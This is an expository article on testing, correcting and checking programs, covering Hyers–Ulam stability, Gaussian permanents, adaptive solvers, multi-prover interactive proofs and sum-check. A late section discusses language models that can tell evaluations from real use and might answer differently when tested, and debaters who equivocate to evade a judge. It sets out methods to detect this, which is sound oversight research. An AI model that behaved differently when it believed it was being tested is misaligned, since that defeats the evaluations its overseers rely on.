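Ar, Blum and colleagues (1993), in *Checking approximate computations over the reals*, point out that no distribution we can sample from over the reals stays the same when shifted or scaled, so they use distributions that stay similar instead. Suppose we draw r from −10,000 to 10,000. Adding an x between 0 and 100 moves at most 0.5% of the probability out of that range, so a trial fails with probability at most 2ε + 0.5%. But the solver must then accept inputs a hundred times larger than the ones the user cares about and be accurate on most of them.

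Linear functions allow a solution that takes less work, which Magniez uses in a tester in *Multi-Linearity Self-Testing with Relative Error*. Since f(y) + f(100 − y) = f(100), we can add the solver's answers at a random y and at 100 − y to get an estimate G of f(100). Whenever x + r exceeds 100, we query x + r − 100 and add G to correct for the wraparound. For f(x) = x/3, x = 99 and r = 40, this gives P(39) + G − P(40) = 13 + 33.33 − 13.33 = 33, which is correct. Every query is now uniform from 0 to 100, though any error in G adds to the error of the result.

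### The median of the trials

The corrector for linear functions took the most common value of P(x + r) − P(r). With rounding, good trials may all give slightly different values, so the approximate corrector takes the median instead.

Suppose the program for f(x) = x/3 has a bug at 20, where it returns 54.00 instead of 6.67, and the user wants f(7) = 2.3333…. With r = 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the five trials give 2.34, 2.33, 2.33, 49.67 and 2.33. Their average is 11.80, but their median is 2.33.

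If P is within η of f at both x + r and r, the trial's result is within 2η of f(x). When more than half the trials are within 2η, fewer than half can lie above f(x) + 2η and fewer than half below f(x) − 2η, so the median is also within 2η. As in the earlier count, if each trial fails with probability at most 1/4, then 19 trials bring the chance that the median is off by more than 2η below 1%.

Running more trials can't always remove the factor of 2. Suppose a solver's answers are η too low on inputs up to N and η too high on larger ones. If the user wants f(N) and the corrector draws r between 0 and N, every trial gives f(N) + 2η. Correction can therefore double the error on an input where the solver was already within η.

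Gemmell and colleagues began this line of work in 1991 with approximate testers and correctors for linear functions, logarithms and floating-point exponentiation. For exponentials, where f(x + y) = f(x) · f(y), the corrector divides P(x + r) by P(r). If both answers are within 1%, the result is within about 2%. In *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size*, Kiwi, Magniez and Santha note that this work assumed a set of inputs closed under the arithmetic, and so didn't deal with the edges of a range.

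For some functions, a small change in the input also changes the answer greatly. The corrector for matrix inverses computed R times the inverse of AR. Over a finite field, AR either has an inverse or doesn't, but a real matrix can be so close to having no inverse that a tiny rounding error in AR changes its inverse enormously. Ar, Blum and colleagues had to allow for this sensitivity in their checkers for matrix inversion, linear systems and determinants.

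### Is a nearly additive function near an additive one?

The approximate linearity test checks whether |P(x + y) − P(x) − P(y)| is below some tolerance. A solver that is within η of a linear function everywhere passes every check with tolerance 3η. To show the converse, that a solver which passes is close to a linear function, we can start by defining g(x) as the corrector's output, as in the exact case. There g turned out to be linear, but here the argument only shows that g(x + y) is always close to g(x) + g(y).

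Stanisław Ulam had asked whether a function with that property must lie near one that satisfies the equation exactly. Donald Hyers proved in 1941 that it must, and mathematicians now call results of this kind Hyers–Ulam stability. The proof repeatedly doubles the input. Suppose h(x + y) differs from h(x) + h(y) by at most η for all x and y. Setting y = x, we get

|h(2x)/2 − h(x)| ≤ η/2

Applying the same inequality at 2x and dividing by 2 shows that h(4x)/4 differs from h(2x)/2 by at most η/4. The next difference is at most η/8, and so on. The values h(2^m · x)/2^m therefore converge to a limit T(x), which is within η/2 + η/4 + η/8 + … = η of h(x). T is exactly additive because h(2^m · x)/2^m is additive to within η/2^m, which tends to 0 as m grows.

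For the rounded version of x/3 at x = 7, successive doublings give 2.33, 4.67/2 = 2.335, 9.33/4 = 2.3325 and 18.67/8 = 2.33375, which approach 7/3. Coppersmith's rounding function is the example that limited the exact test, but on the ordinary integers a user who can tolerate an error of 1 could use it as it is. It rounds x to the nearest multiple of 3, so it is never more than 3 away from additive and always within 1 of the linear function x.

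Hyers's proof doubles x indefinitely, but programs accept only a limited range of inputs. Funda Ergün, Ravi Kumar and Ronitt Rubinfeld solved this problem for a constant tolerance. Kiwi and colleagues found a simpler argument, which extends a function g from the whole numbers between −n and n to all whole numbers. They write x as qn + r, where q and r are whole numbers, and define the extension at x as q · g(n) + g(r). They then apply the doubling argument to the extension. If g is additive to within η on the original range, it is within 2η of the straight line through (0, 0) and (n, g(n)) there.

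Their theorem for programs gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose at most 0.1% of checks fail when x and y come from a range four times as wide as the one of interest. Then some linear function differs from P by at most 34 times the test's tolerance on all but 6.4% of the inputs of interest. In the exact case, the same failure rate left at most 0.15% of inputs wrong. If a user sets the tolerance to 3η so that solvers with errors of at most η pass, the test can therefore rule out only solvers that often err by more than 102η.

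### Errors that grow with the input

Floating-point programs keep a fixed number of significant figures, so their errors grow with the size of the numbers. With six figures, a program can store a value near 2 to within 0.000005 but a value near 2,000,000 only to within 5. A tester with a tolerance of 0.00001 would reject this program on large inputs, while a tester with a tolerance of 10 would pass a program that returns 7 when the right answer is 2.

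Kiwi and colleagues therefore let the tolerance grow in proportion to |x|^p, for any p from 0 up to but not including 1. The distance from the nearest linear function is then at most a multiple of the tolerance at x, and the multiplier involves

C_p = (1 + 2^p) / (2 − 2^p)

This is 2 for p = 0, about 4.1 for p = 1/2 and about 21 for p = 0.9. It grows without limit as p approaches 1, because each doubling in Hyers's proof multiplies the size of the steps by 2^(p−1), and at p = 1 they stop shrinking.

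The theorem is false at p = 1. If g(x) = x · log₂(x + 1), then g(x + y) differs from g(x) + g(y) by at most x + y for all x, y ≥ 0. But g(x)/x rises from 1 at x = 1 to almost 20 at x = 1,000,000, so no single slope fits g. This case matters because keeping a fixed number of significant figures produces an error proportional to x when f is linear.

Magniez solved it by changing the test. If x is small, the new test first doubles it k times, until it is at least half the size of the range, and then checks whether

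|P(2^k · x + y) − 2^k · P(x) − P(y)| ≤ θn

Here n is the size of the range and θ is the permitted error per unit of input. Suppose n = 1,000 and θ = 0.01, so the tolerance is 10. The ordinary test would miss an error of 0.1 in P(3). The new test multiplies 3 by 256 to get 768, which increases the error to 25.6, so the check fails. If a fraction δ of checks fails, with δ below 1/96, then P is within 32θx of a linear function for all but a fraction 16δ of the inputs. Another version replaces n in the tolerance with the program's estimate of f(n), so that the test measures error relative to the answer.

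### Polynomials magnify small errors

The weights in Lipton's corrector are binomial coefficients with alternating signs. In a finite field their size doesn't matter, because a right answer has no error to multiply. Over the reals, if each answer can be off by as much as η, the result can be off by as much as η times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 2^(d+1) − 1 for a polynomial of degree d.

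The 2 × 2 permanent from before shows this. Over the ordinary integers, the permanent of A + tR is 10 + 30t + 17t², so the answers at t = 1, 2 and 3 should be 57, 138 and 253. If the solver returns 57.1, 137.9 and 253.1, the corrector computes

3 · 57.1 − 3 · 137.9 + 253.1 = 10.7

An error of 0.1 per answer has grown by a factor of 7, to 0.7. For degree 10 the factor is 2,047, and for degree 50 it is about 2 × 10¹⁵, enough to use up nearly all of the roughly 16 digits in standard double-precision arithmetic. Moving the queries closer to the target doesn't help, because t = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 have the same weights.

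The factor is this large because all the queries lie on one side of the target. If the corrector instead queries at t = ±1, ±2, …, ±6, it can recover any polynomial of degree up to 11, and the absolute values of the weights add up to only about 3.4.

But then r has to come from a much wider range than x, so that x + tr has nearly the same distribution for every x. If that range is 100 times as wide, a polynomial of degree 10 can take values 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ times as large there. A solver accurate to 16 significant figures could then make errors 10,000 times as large as the value the user wants.

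Approximate correction is still possible for some functions despite these difficulties. Ergün, Kumar and Rubinfeld showed how to test and correct approximate programs for polynomials, and for functions with an addition theorem, which gives f(x + y) in terms of f(x) and f(y). Their error bounds are absolute, meaning the tolerance is the same for every input.

### Permanents of Gaussian matrices

A well-known open problem about permanents concerns the gap between exact and approximate answers. If the entries of an n × n matrix are independent standard Gaussians (real or complex random numbers that follow a bell curve), the average squared size of its permanent is n!, so √(n!) is a natural unit for errors. If a solver approximates the permanents of most such matrices, can we use it to find the permanent of a particular matrix A?

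We can draw a Gaussian matrix R and consider the line (1 − t)R + tA, which runs from R at t = 0 to A at t = 1. The permanent along this line is a polynomial in t of degree n. The queries look Gaussian only while t is close to 0, and t has to shrink roughly as 1/n because each of the n² entries reveals a little about A. The corrector therefore has to extrapolate from a short stretch near t = 0 to t = 1.

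If the answers are exact, this distance causes no problem. Boson sampling experiments send identical photons through a random optical network, and squared permanents give the probabilities of the outcomes. *Exponential improvements to the average-case hardness of BosonSampling* (2024) credits Aaronson and Arkhipov with using the permanent to show that computing these probabilities exactly is #P-hard for random experiments as well as in the worst case.

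If the answers are only approximate, the corrector fails even for tiny matrices. For a 2 × 2 matrix and queries at t = −0.01, 0 and 0.01, the weights are 4,950, −9,999 and 5,050, so an error of η in each answer can grow to 19,999η. For a 10 × 10 matrix with 11 evenly spaced queries over the same interval, the factor is about 3 × 10²³.

Aaronson and Arkhipov conjectured that approximation is nevertheless hard. *Founding Quantum Cryptography on Quantum Advantage, or, Towards Cryptography from #P-Hardness* (2024) presents their Permanent-of-Gaussians Conjecture as the claim that a fast randomised procedure could solve every problem in #P by using any solver that estimates the permanent to within a relative error of 1/p(n) on all but a 1/q(n) fraction of Gaussian matrices, for some polynomials p and q.

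Arora and colleagues explain why the known results don't prove the conjecture. It is #P-hard to approximate the permanent of *every* integer matrix to within a constant factor, and it is also #P-hard to compute the permanent *exactly* for a modest fraction of matrices over a large finite field. Under the conjecture, the problem remains hard even when the answers need only be approximate and only for a fraction of matrices, and no known proof covers that case.

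The conjecture was still open in 2026. *Exponential improvements* came exponentially closer to the error the conjecture requires but did not reach it. The paper also suggests that one might prove random boson sampling hard to simulate without proving the conjecture. *On computational complexity and average-case hardness of shallow-depth boson sampling* (2026) likewise proves hardness only up to a certain level of imprecision, for networks with few layers.

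There has been more progress on a companion conjecture, which says that Gaussian permanents are rarely very close to zero. Aaronson and Arkhipov needed this because an error that is small compared with √(n!) can be large compared with a tiny permanent. Koehler and Leung (2026) announced a proof in July, in *Anticoncentration of the Permanent in Ginibre Ensembles*. For complex Gaussian matrices, they show that the permanent is smaller than s · √(n!) with probability at most a constant times n · s². For n = 100 and s = 0.001, this bound is a constant times 1 in 10,000. On all other matrices, an error of 0.00001 · √(n!) is at most 1% of the permanent.

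When Aaronson reported the proof in August, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, he said that he hadn't verified the details. *Weak Permanent Anti-Concentration for Random Gaussian Matrices in Boson Sampling* (Meng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a weaker bound. *Anticoncentration of Complex Gaussian Hafnians* (2026) applies an argument close to Koehler and Leung's to hafnians, which replace permanents in a related experiment. None of these results shows that approximating Gaussian permanents is hard.

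Arora and colleagues showed how to test an approximate solver for Gaussian permanents, though nobody knows how to correct one. Their method requires a solver that handles every size up to n. For each size k, the tester draws random Gaussian matrices and checks whether the solver's answers for sizes k and k − 1 roughly satisfy the first-row rule that links permanents of those two sizes.

Errors can build up from one matrix size to the next. A bound on the worst error grows by a factor of about √(log n) at each size, so after n sizes it is useless. Arora and colleagues track the root-mean-square error instead. The first-row entries are independent and average zero, so the errors they multiply partly cancel. Measured in units of √(k!), the error carried over from the smaller matrices doesn't grow, and each size adds only a little new error.

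A few enormous answers could still dominate the average, so the tester also rejects a solver whose answers are too large too often. If a solver for 100 × 100 matrices passes with the tester's error parameter set to one in a million, then with high probability its root-mean-square error over all but a tiny fraction of matrices is at most 2% of √(100!). The user then knows that the solver approximates the permanents of most Gaussian matrices, but there is still no known way to use it to approximate the permanent of one particular matrix.

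## What if the solver's answers depend on what it was asked before?

The correctors so far work even if an adversary chooses which inputs the solver gets wrong, provided those inputs are fixed before the corrector draws its random numbers. Without that condition, the probability that a query lands on a faulty input may exceed ε. An ordinary program that keeps no records meets the condition automatically, but a solver with a memory might not, because its answer to the second query can depend on the first.

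### Two queries give the input away

A solver that receives both of the linear corrector's queries, x + r and r, can find x by subtracting the second from the first.

For the earlier function f(x) = 17x modulo 101, f(6) = 1. Suppose a solver answers correctly except when a query is 6 less than the previous one, in which case it returns its previous answer minus 50. With r = 40, the corrector first queries 46 and gets 75, which is right. It then queries 40 and gets 25 instead of 74. The difference is 50 for this and every other choice of r, so the corrector's vote is unanimously for 50 instead of 1.

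Measuring the error rate wouldn't expose this solver. After any query, it is wrong on just one of the 101 possible next queries, and it fails about 3% of the linearity checks, as a harmless solver with an error rate of 1% would. The 2ε bound doesn't hold because it requires the second query to be random even after the solver's errors are fixed. Here the position of the error depends on x + r, and x and x + r together determine the second query.

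Lipton's corrector for permanents has the same weakness. A solver that remembers the first two queries, A + R and A + 2R, can recover A by computing 2(A + R) − (A + 2R). With the quadratic curves of Gemmell and Sudan, the solver needs three queries to find x, because two points on the curve reveal nothing about it. More generally, a curve built from m random points hides x from anyone who sees at most m queries. But a polynomial of degree d has degree up to dm along that curve, so interpolation takes dm + 1 queries, and a solver that receives all of them always has enough to find x.

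Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, in *The Power of Adaptiveness and Additional Queries in Random-Self-Reductions*, point out another leak in adaptive reductions, where later queries depend on earlier answers. The definition requires each query to hide x only when all earlier answers are right, so after a wrong answer, a single later query may reveal something about x. This doesn't affect the kε error bound for a fixed solver, because the run is the same as with a perfect solver until the first wrong answer, and the bound already covers the chance of a wrong answer. But a solver with memory could give a wrong answer early to learn more about x from the next query.

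A user could avoid this by asking questions that don't depend on x. To find one value of a parity function, for instance, the user could ask for all n coefficients and compute the value from them. Feigenbaum and colleagues call such reductions oblivious and note that they exist only for problems where, at each input size, a short stored string would let a fast program answer every question, so for harder problems the queries have to depend on x.

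### Checking a single answer

The theory of program checkers deals with fixed answers more explicitly. Blum and Kannan define a checker for a function f as a fast randomised procedure that takes an input x, may run the program P on any inputs it likes, and meets two conditions:

- if P is right on every input, the checker says "correct" with high probability;
- if P(x) is wrong, the checker says "faulty" with high probability.

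If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may either accept or reject. A checker can't correct P's wrong answers, but it doesn't need P to have a low error rate. It must detect a wrong P(x) even if P is wrong on nearly every input.

Their checker for graph isomorphism is an example. A graph is a set of numbered points, some joined by lines, and two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one turns it into the other. Let G be the path 1–2–3–4 and H the path 2–4–1–3. They are isomorphic, but when asked whether they are, P may answer yes or no.

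If P outputs "isomorphic", the checker uses P to find a renumbering. It marks point 1 of G by attaching a distinctive cluster of extra points, attaches the same cluster to each point of H in turn, and uses P to test whether the two marked graphs are isomorphic. Point 1 of G is an end of its path, so a correct P rejects point 1 of H, which is in the middle, and accepts point 2. The checker leaves those marks in place and repeats the process for the next point of G with a new kind of cluster. It eventually matches 1, 2, 3, 4 with 2, 4, 1, 3, and then compares the lines of the two graphs directly. For graphs with n points, this takes at most n(n + 1)/2 further calls. If P accepts no point at some stage, or the lines don't match at the end, the checker outputs "faulty". It never confirms a false claim of isomorphism, because no renumbering can make the lines of non-isomorphic graphs match.

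If P answers "not isomorphic", the checker has no renumbering to look for. Instead, it tosses a coin to choose G or H, randomly renumbers the points of the chosen graph to get a graph K, and asks P whether G and K are isomorphic. If G and H differ, a correct P answers yes exactly when K came from G. But here both are paths on four points, and renumbering either one gives each of the 12 possible numbered paths with equal probability. K therefore carries no information about the coin, and P's answer matches the coin half the time. The probability that P passes all 20 rounds is below one in a million.

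Neither half of this checker relies on P being fixed. A memory wouldn't help P pass the comparison of lines or guess a coin flip that K contains no information about. Other checkers do rely on P being fixed, and the general theory shows how much they gain from that assumption.

### A prover with fixed answers

An interactive proof is a conversation in which a fast randomised verifier questions a prover of unlimited computing power and decides whether to believe a claim. In a function-restricted interactive proof, the prover has to answer as a fixed function would. To prove that the answer to a yes/no problem L is yes on input x, the verifier must meet two requirements:

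- if the answer is yes, and the prover correctly answers questions about L, the verifier accepts with high probability;
- if the answer is no, the verifier rejects with high probability whatever fixed function the prover uses.

This definition is useful for programs because an honest prover only has to solve L, and a program for L can't be expected to answer questions about anything else.

Blum and Kannan proved that a problem L has a checker exactly when both L and its complement (the same problem with yes and no swapped) have function-restricted proofs. Given those two proofs, the checker runs the program P on x. If P answers yes, the checker runs the verifier for L with P as the prover. If P answers no, it runs the verifier for the complement, swapping P's answers. It outputs "correct" if the verifier accepts. When P is right on every input, it acts as the honest prover, but if P is wrong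 on x, the statement being proved is false.

Conversely, suppose L has a checker. To verify that x is in L, the verifier asks the prover about x, rejects if the answer is no, and otherwise runs the checker with the prover in place of the program P. If the prover is a fixed function that answers yes when x is not in L, it is a program with a wrong answer on x, so the checker catches it. The same protocol with yes and no swapped works for the complement of L.

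Some problems have no checker. *The Complexity of Decision versus Search* (Bellare and Goldwasser, 1992) constructs such problems in NP, assuming that certain very large complexity classes differ. The question of whether the satisfiability of logical formulas has a checker stayed open for decades.

### Keeping provers apart

A verifier can't see whether a prover is answering from a fixed table or adapting its answers to earlier questions. Police have the same difficulty with two suspects, and usually question them in separate rooms. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser proved in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* that a verifier can establish the same things with a fixed table of answers as with several provers who can't communicate.

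A fixed table can replace separated provers, since it can list what each prover would say after each sequence of questions. To replace a fixed table with separated provers, suppose the verifier wants to ask the table 100 questions. It takes 20,000 separated provers in a random order, puts each question to the next 50, and rejects unless all 50 agree. The majority answers of all 20,000 provers to each possible question form a fixed table, which can't prove anything false. The verifier accepts a different answer only if all 50 provers it asks are in the minority. At most 10,000 provers are in the minority and at least 15,000 are still unused, so this happens with probability at most (2/3)⁵⁰ for each question. Over 100 questions, the total probability is below one in six million.

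Two provers are enough if the verifier repeats the procedure. Each time, the verifier asks the first prover all 100 questions and the second prover one of them, picked at random. The second prover receives only one question, so its answers are a fixed function of that question. If the first prover departs from that function on any question, comparing the two provers' answers reveals this with probability at least 1/100. If it does so in every repetition, 459 repetitions will expose it with probability above 99%.

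Separation makes the verifier much more powerful. A single prover that may adapt its answers to earlier questions can convince a fast verifier of the answers to problems in PSPACE, those a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that separated provers can do the same for all of NEXP, the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Researchers believe NEXP is far larger than PSPACE. For problems solvable in exponential time, the provers also need only exponential time, so the hardest of those problems have checkers.

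The separation has to cover questions sent together as well as questions sent one after another. Fortnow and colleagues learned this from an error in an earlier version of their paper. They had assumed that runs of a protocol sent in one batch behave independently if the provers can't communicate, and they withdrew two results that depended on that assumption.

Their counterexample is small enough to check by hand. The verifier sends a random bit a to one prover and b to the other, gets back bits c and d, and accepts if (a or c) differs from (b or d). The provers' best chance of being accepted is 1/2. If the verifier plays two rounds at once, they can beat the 1/4 they would get by playing each round separately. Each prover replies 00 when both of its bits are 0 and 11 otherwise. The verifier then accepts both rounds whenever exactly one prover received 00, which has probability 2 · ¼ · ¾,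 or 3/8. The provers gain by letting each answer depend on the other question in the batch.

### Fresh copies of a model

A language model fits this scheme better than a suspect does, because people can copy it. Its reply depends on its weights (the numbers set in training), the text it receives, and the random draws it uses to pick words. If the weights stay frozen and each query goes to a fresh copy that receives only that query and the same standard instructions, the model is close to a fixed solver. A running conversation breaks this condition, as do shared files, a search tool that returns earlier transcripts, or further training on the answers between queries.

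If each copy of the solver makes its own random draws, the kε bound still holds, where the error rate ε is now the chance of a wrong reply averaged over both the queries and the draws.

The linear corrector needs even less than this. In every trial, it could send x + r to one copy and r to another, and let both remember everything. Each copy receives only independent random numbers, whatever x is, so x stays hidden unless the two copies share their queries. The only other requirement is that each copy's error rate stays low whatever its history. For a 10 × 10 permanent, a curve built from three random points would need 31 separated copies, and the combined queries of any three would reveal nothing about the matrix.

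### Questioning an earlier version of a debater

In debate, two AI systems argue for competing answers before a human judge, who can follow only a short piece of the argument. In 2019 a team at OpenAI tested this with people as debaters, mostly on physics puzzles. They found that the dishonest debater could avoid defeat by using a phrase in one sense to defend one step and in another sense to defend the next.

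Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10 (there are four), because there are three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the first part, and 5 and 7 if challenged on the second. Each reply is defensible alone, and the judge sees only the part under challenge. In this case an opponent could point out that 5 appears twice. But the team's physics debates depended on phrases like "the displacement due to the iceberg", which have too many readings to sort out in a few hundred characters.

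The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate and quote the reply to the judge. The copy has no information about which step has since come under attack, so it can't fit its definition to the attack. If copies consistently say that "between 5 and 10" excludes 5, the second part is false. If they include 5 in both ranges, the two parts can't simply be added. If different copies give different definitions, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction. In the idealised theory, cross-examination expands the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the same expansion as replacing one adapting prover with several separated ones.

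Human debaters can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes, such as teams of two in which one partner leaves the room before the debate starts. With AI systems, they worried that training under the rule would reward a dishonest debater for giving answers that its opponent, a copy of the same model, can't predict but that its own earlier copies can still match. The team thought the resulting game might have no stable solution.

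### What the copies still have in common

Copies that can't communicate can still follow a common policy because they have the same weights. A policy that maps each query to an answer is a fixed function, so the corrector's earlier guarantees still apply, whether the errors are accidental or deliberate. Because no copy can tell which queries are being used to correct the answer at x = 6, the policy would have to be wrong on at least a quarter of all queries to make the linear corrector fail there in most trials, and a tester would notice that error rate.

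But the policy may also use something that all the copies can see, such as the date. Suppose a model is right on 99 days out of 100 and wrong about everything on the remaining day. Its average error rate is 1%, but on the bad day every trial fails, so voting doesn't help. The error rate has to be low when the user runs the corrector, but a tester measures it only under test conditions.

A random self-reduction offers some protection here. The tester and the corrector both send uniformly random queries, so a single query doesn't show whether it is part of a test. Ordinary tests of language models lack this property. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time,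 compared with 92% for the human baseline.

A model that can recognise a test could answer differently in one, even if it doesn't always do so. Anyone who wants to rely on a corrector therefore has to check that the solver is fixed. One way is to send the same query to many copies in different surroundings (alone, after other questions, on different dates, in an apparent test, in apparent real work) and compare how often they answer wrongly. Another is to mix test queries at random into real use, with the same wording and format. Both can reveal dependence on cues the user thought to vary or reproduce, but a model could still respond to a cue that nobody included.

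## How did the permanent lead to interactive proofs for all of PSPACE?

A user who can't be sure that a solver is fixed can ask it to prove each answer. In an interactive proof, a user with little computing power can check an answer even if the solver adapts to every question and is wrong on nearly every input. Theorists had known a few such proofs since the mid-1980s, but they developed the powerful ones from Lipton's corrector for the permanent within a few weeks at the end of 1989.

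### Proof by conversation

Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* illustrates the problem with 150 quarrelsome knights who must sit at a round table so that neighbours get along. Anyone can check a proposed seating in minutes. But if no seating works, nobody knows a short way to prove it, and trying every seating would take far longer than the age of the universe. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The class co-NP contains the problems in which every no answer has such a proof.

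Babai and, independently, Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff proposed in 1985 to replace the written proof with a conversation. The verifier is fast and tosses coins, while the prover has unlimited computing power and may base each reply on everything it has received so far. A yes/no problem has an interactive proof if some verifier meets two conditions:

- completeness: if the answer is yes, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3;
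- soundness: if the answer is no, no prover makes it accept with probability above 1/3.

Repeating the conversation and taking a majority vote brings both chances of error close to zero. *Permanent and Interactive Proofs* (Rao, 2020) explains why the coins are essential. Without them, a prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance. The verifier could then check the transcript like any written proof, so only problems in NP would have interactive proofs.

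PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The computation may take exponentially long, because the computer can reuse its memory. PSPACE contains both NP and co-NP.

Every problem that has an interactive proof is in PSPACE. Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, shows this by arranging all possible conversations between the prover and the verifier in a tree. A computer works out a number for each point in the tree, taking the highest value among the branches when the prover sends the next message and the average when the verifier does. The number at the root is the highest probability of acceptance that any prover can achieve. The computer needs little memory because it can work through the tree one branch at a time. Before 1989, however, most theorists expected interactive proofs to cover only slightly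 more than NP.

### Seven weeks of e-mail

On 27 November 1989, Noam Nisan e-mailed some colleagues a proof that several separated provers can convince a verifier of the value of a permanent. Babai reports that Lipton's corrector helped guide Nisan's approach. Separated provers amount to a fixed table of answers, and a corrector can use such a table if most of its answers are right. A verifier can also test the table, starting from 1 × 1 matrices. Once it can correct the answers for one size, it can use the first-row rule to check the answers for random matrices of the next size.

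Nisan's multi-prover proofs for all of co-NP were surprising because of earlier work on oracles. Complexity theorists often test a conjecture by imagining that every computer can consult the same black box, called an oracle. Most proofs known at the time stayed valid whatever the oracle was. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had constructed an oracle with which some co-NP problems have no interactive proof, and together with John Rompel they had extended this result to several provers. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, suggest a simple reason why the oracle was no obstacle. The permanent is a particular function that doesn't change when computers gain an oracle, so with a sufficiently complex oracle it no longer captures every counting problem.

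Fortnow, then in his first year as an assistant professor in Chicago, wondered whether a single prover would be enough. On the blog Computational Complexity (2009), he called this the start of "the most exciting seven weeks of my research career". By 11 December he, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Nisan had a single-prover protocol for the permanent, and two days later they e-mailed it to about three dozen people. Seinosuke Toda had shown that summer that a program for the permanent would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. The hierarchy consists of questions with a fixed number of alternating "for every" and "there exists" clauses. All of its problems, including those in co-NP, therefore had interactive proofs.

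Babai guessed that more than a dozen people then raced to extend the protocol to PSPACE. On 26 December 1989, Adi Shamir announced that he had done it. On 17 January 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund sent out their proof that every problem in NEXP has an interactive proof with two separated provers.

### From two claims about permanents to one

In the protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, the prover claims that an n × n matrix A has permanent s modulo a prime p. The verifier reduces this to a claim about a smaller matrix:

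1. It asks for the permanents of the n minors of A, the matrices left after removing the first row and one column. It rejects unless the first-row rule gives s.
2. It takes two of these claims, perm(C) = c and perm(D) = d, and asks for the permanent of C + t(D − C) as a polynomial in t. The prover replies with the coefficients of some polynomial g. The verifier rejects unless g(0) = c and g(1) = d.
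3. It draws α at random from F_p, sends it to the prover, and replaces the two claims with a single one, that C + α(D − C) has permanent g(α).
4. It keeps merging claims in this way until one is left, about a matrix of size n − 1. Then it starts again with that matrix, and continues down to size 1, where it can read off the permanent.

Suppose s is wrong. Then at least one claim about a minor is also wrong, because correct claims would give the true permanent under the first-row rule. When the verifier merges a wrong claim with another, g can't be the true polynomial f, because f has the right values at both 0 and 1. For matrices of size r, f and g have degree at most r, so they agree at no more than r points. The merged claim is therefore also wrong, except with probability at most r/p.

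We can see this with the matrix from before, whose rows are (1, 2) and (3, 4) and whose permanent is 10. Suppose a prover claims 7 modulo 11. The minors are the single numbers 4 and 3, so the first-row rule gives 1·4 + 2·3 = 10. To defend 7, the prover could say that the minors have permanents 4 and 7, since 1·4 + 2·7 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. (The verifier would notice this at once with 1 × 1 minors, but it couldn't with larger ones.) The true polynomial along the line is 4 − t. The prover has to send 4 + 3t, the only polynomial of degree at most 1 with values 4 and 7 at t = 0 and 1. The two polynomials agree only at t = 0. If the verifier draws α = 2, the prover must then claim that the number 2 has permanent 10.

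A full run has n(n − 1)/2 merges, and Lund and colleagues bound the probability that a false claim survives all of them by n³/p. For matrices of 0s and 1s, they choose a prime p between n! and 2 · n!, so the permanent modulo p equals the permanent itself. A 100 × 100 matrix then requires a prime of about 158 digits, 99 expansions and 4,950 merges, and a false claim survives with probability below 10⁻¹⁵¹. Computing the permanent with an n · 2ⁿ formula would take about 10³² steps.

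Babai suggested merging all the minors at once along a curve through them, which reduces the number of rounds from about n² to about n. Reducing it to a constant would be far more surprising, because the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to one of its lowest levels.

### The sum-check protocol

Converting a question into a permanent can be clumsy. In Babai's story, the question about 150 knights becomes the permanent of a matrix with 103,680,300 rows. Babai and Fortnow, and Shamir, found a more direct version of the protocol, now called sum-check. The prover claims a value for the sum of a polynomial h(x₁, …, xₙ) over all 2ⁿ ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1. The verifier can compute h at any single point but can't add up all 2ⁿ values.

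Wu sets out the steps in *The sum-check protocol*. In round 1 the prover sends a polynomial in z, which should equal the sum of h with x₁ = z and the other variables running over 0 and 1. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at z = 0 and z = 1 add up to the claimed sum. It then picks a random α₁, and the polynomial's value at α₁ becomes the claimed value of a sum over one fewer variable. After n rounds no sum is left, and the verifier computes h(α₁, …, αₙ) itself.

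Take h = x₁x₂ + x₁ over F₁₁. Its values at 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the sum is 3. Suppose the verifier draws α₁ = 5 and α₂ = 7. Here is one run with an honest prover and one with a prover that claims 4:

| Step | Honest prover | Lying prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 3 | 4 |
| First message | 3z | 4z |
| Check at 0 and 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 |
| New claim, at z = 5 | 15, which is 4 | 20, which is 9 |
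| Second message | 5z + 5 | 9z |
| Check at 0 and 1 | 5 + 10 = 15, which is 4 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| Final claim, at z = 7 | 40, which is 7 | 63, which is 8 |
| h(5, 7), which is 7 | accept | reject |

The lying prover can't send the honest first message, 3x₁, because its values at 0 and 1 don't add up to 4. It has to send a different polynomial of degree at most 1, which agrees with the honest one at no more than one of the 11 points. So the prover gets away with the lie in round 1 with probability at most 1/11. In this run, that would have happened if α₁ had been 0, where 4z and 3z agree, and the prover could have told the truth from then on. Round 2 gives it another chance of at most 1/11, so it escapes overall with probability at most 21/121, or about 17%. In general, if h has degree at most d in each variable, the bound is nd/p, and a large enough prime p makes this as small as the verifier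 likes.

The verifier must draw α₁ after the prover sends its message. A prover that knew in advance that α₁ would be 5 could send 9z + 3. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 15, which is 4 modulo 11. Its value at 5 is 48, which is also 4 modulo 11, the correct value there. Every later claim would then be true, and the verifier would accept the wrong sum.

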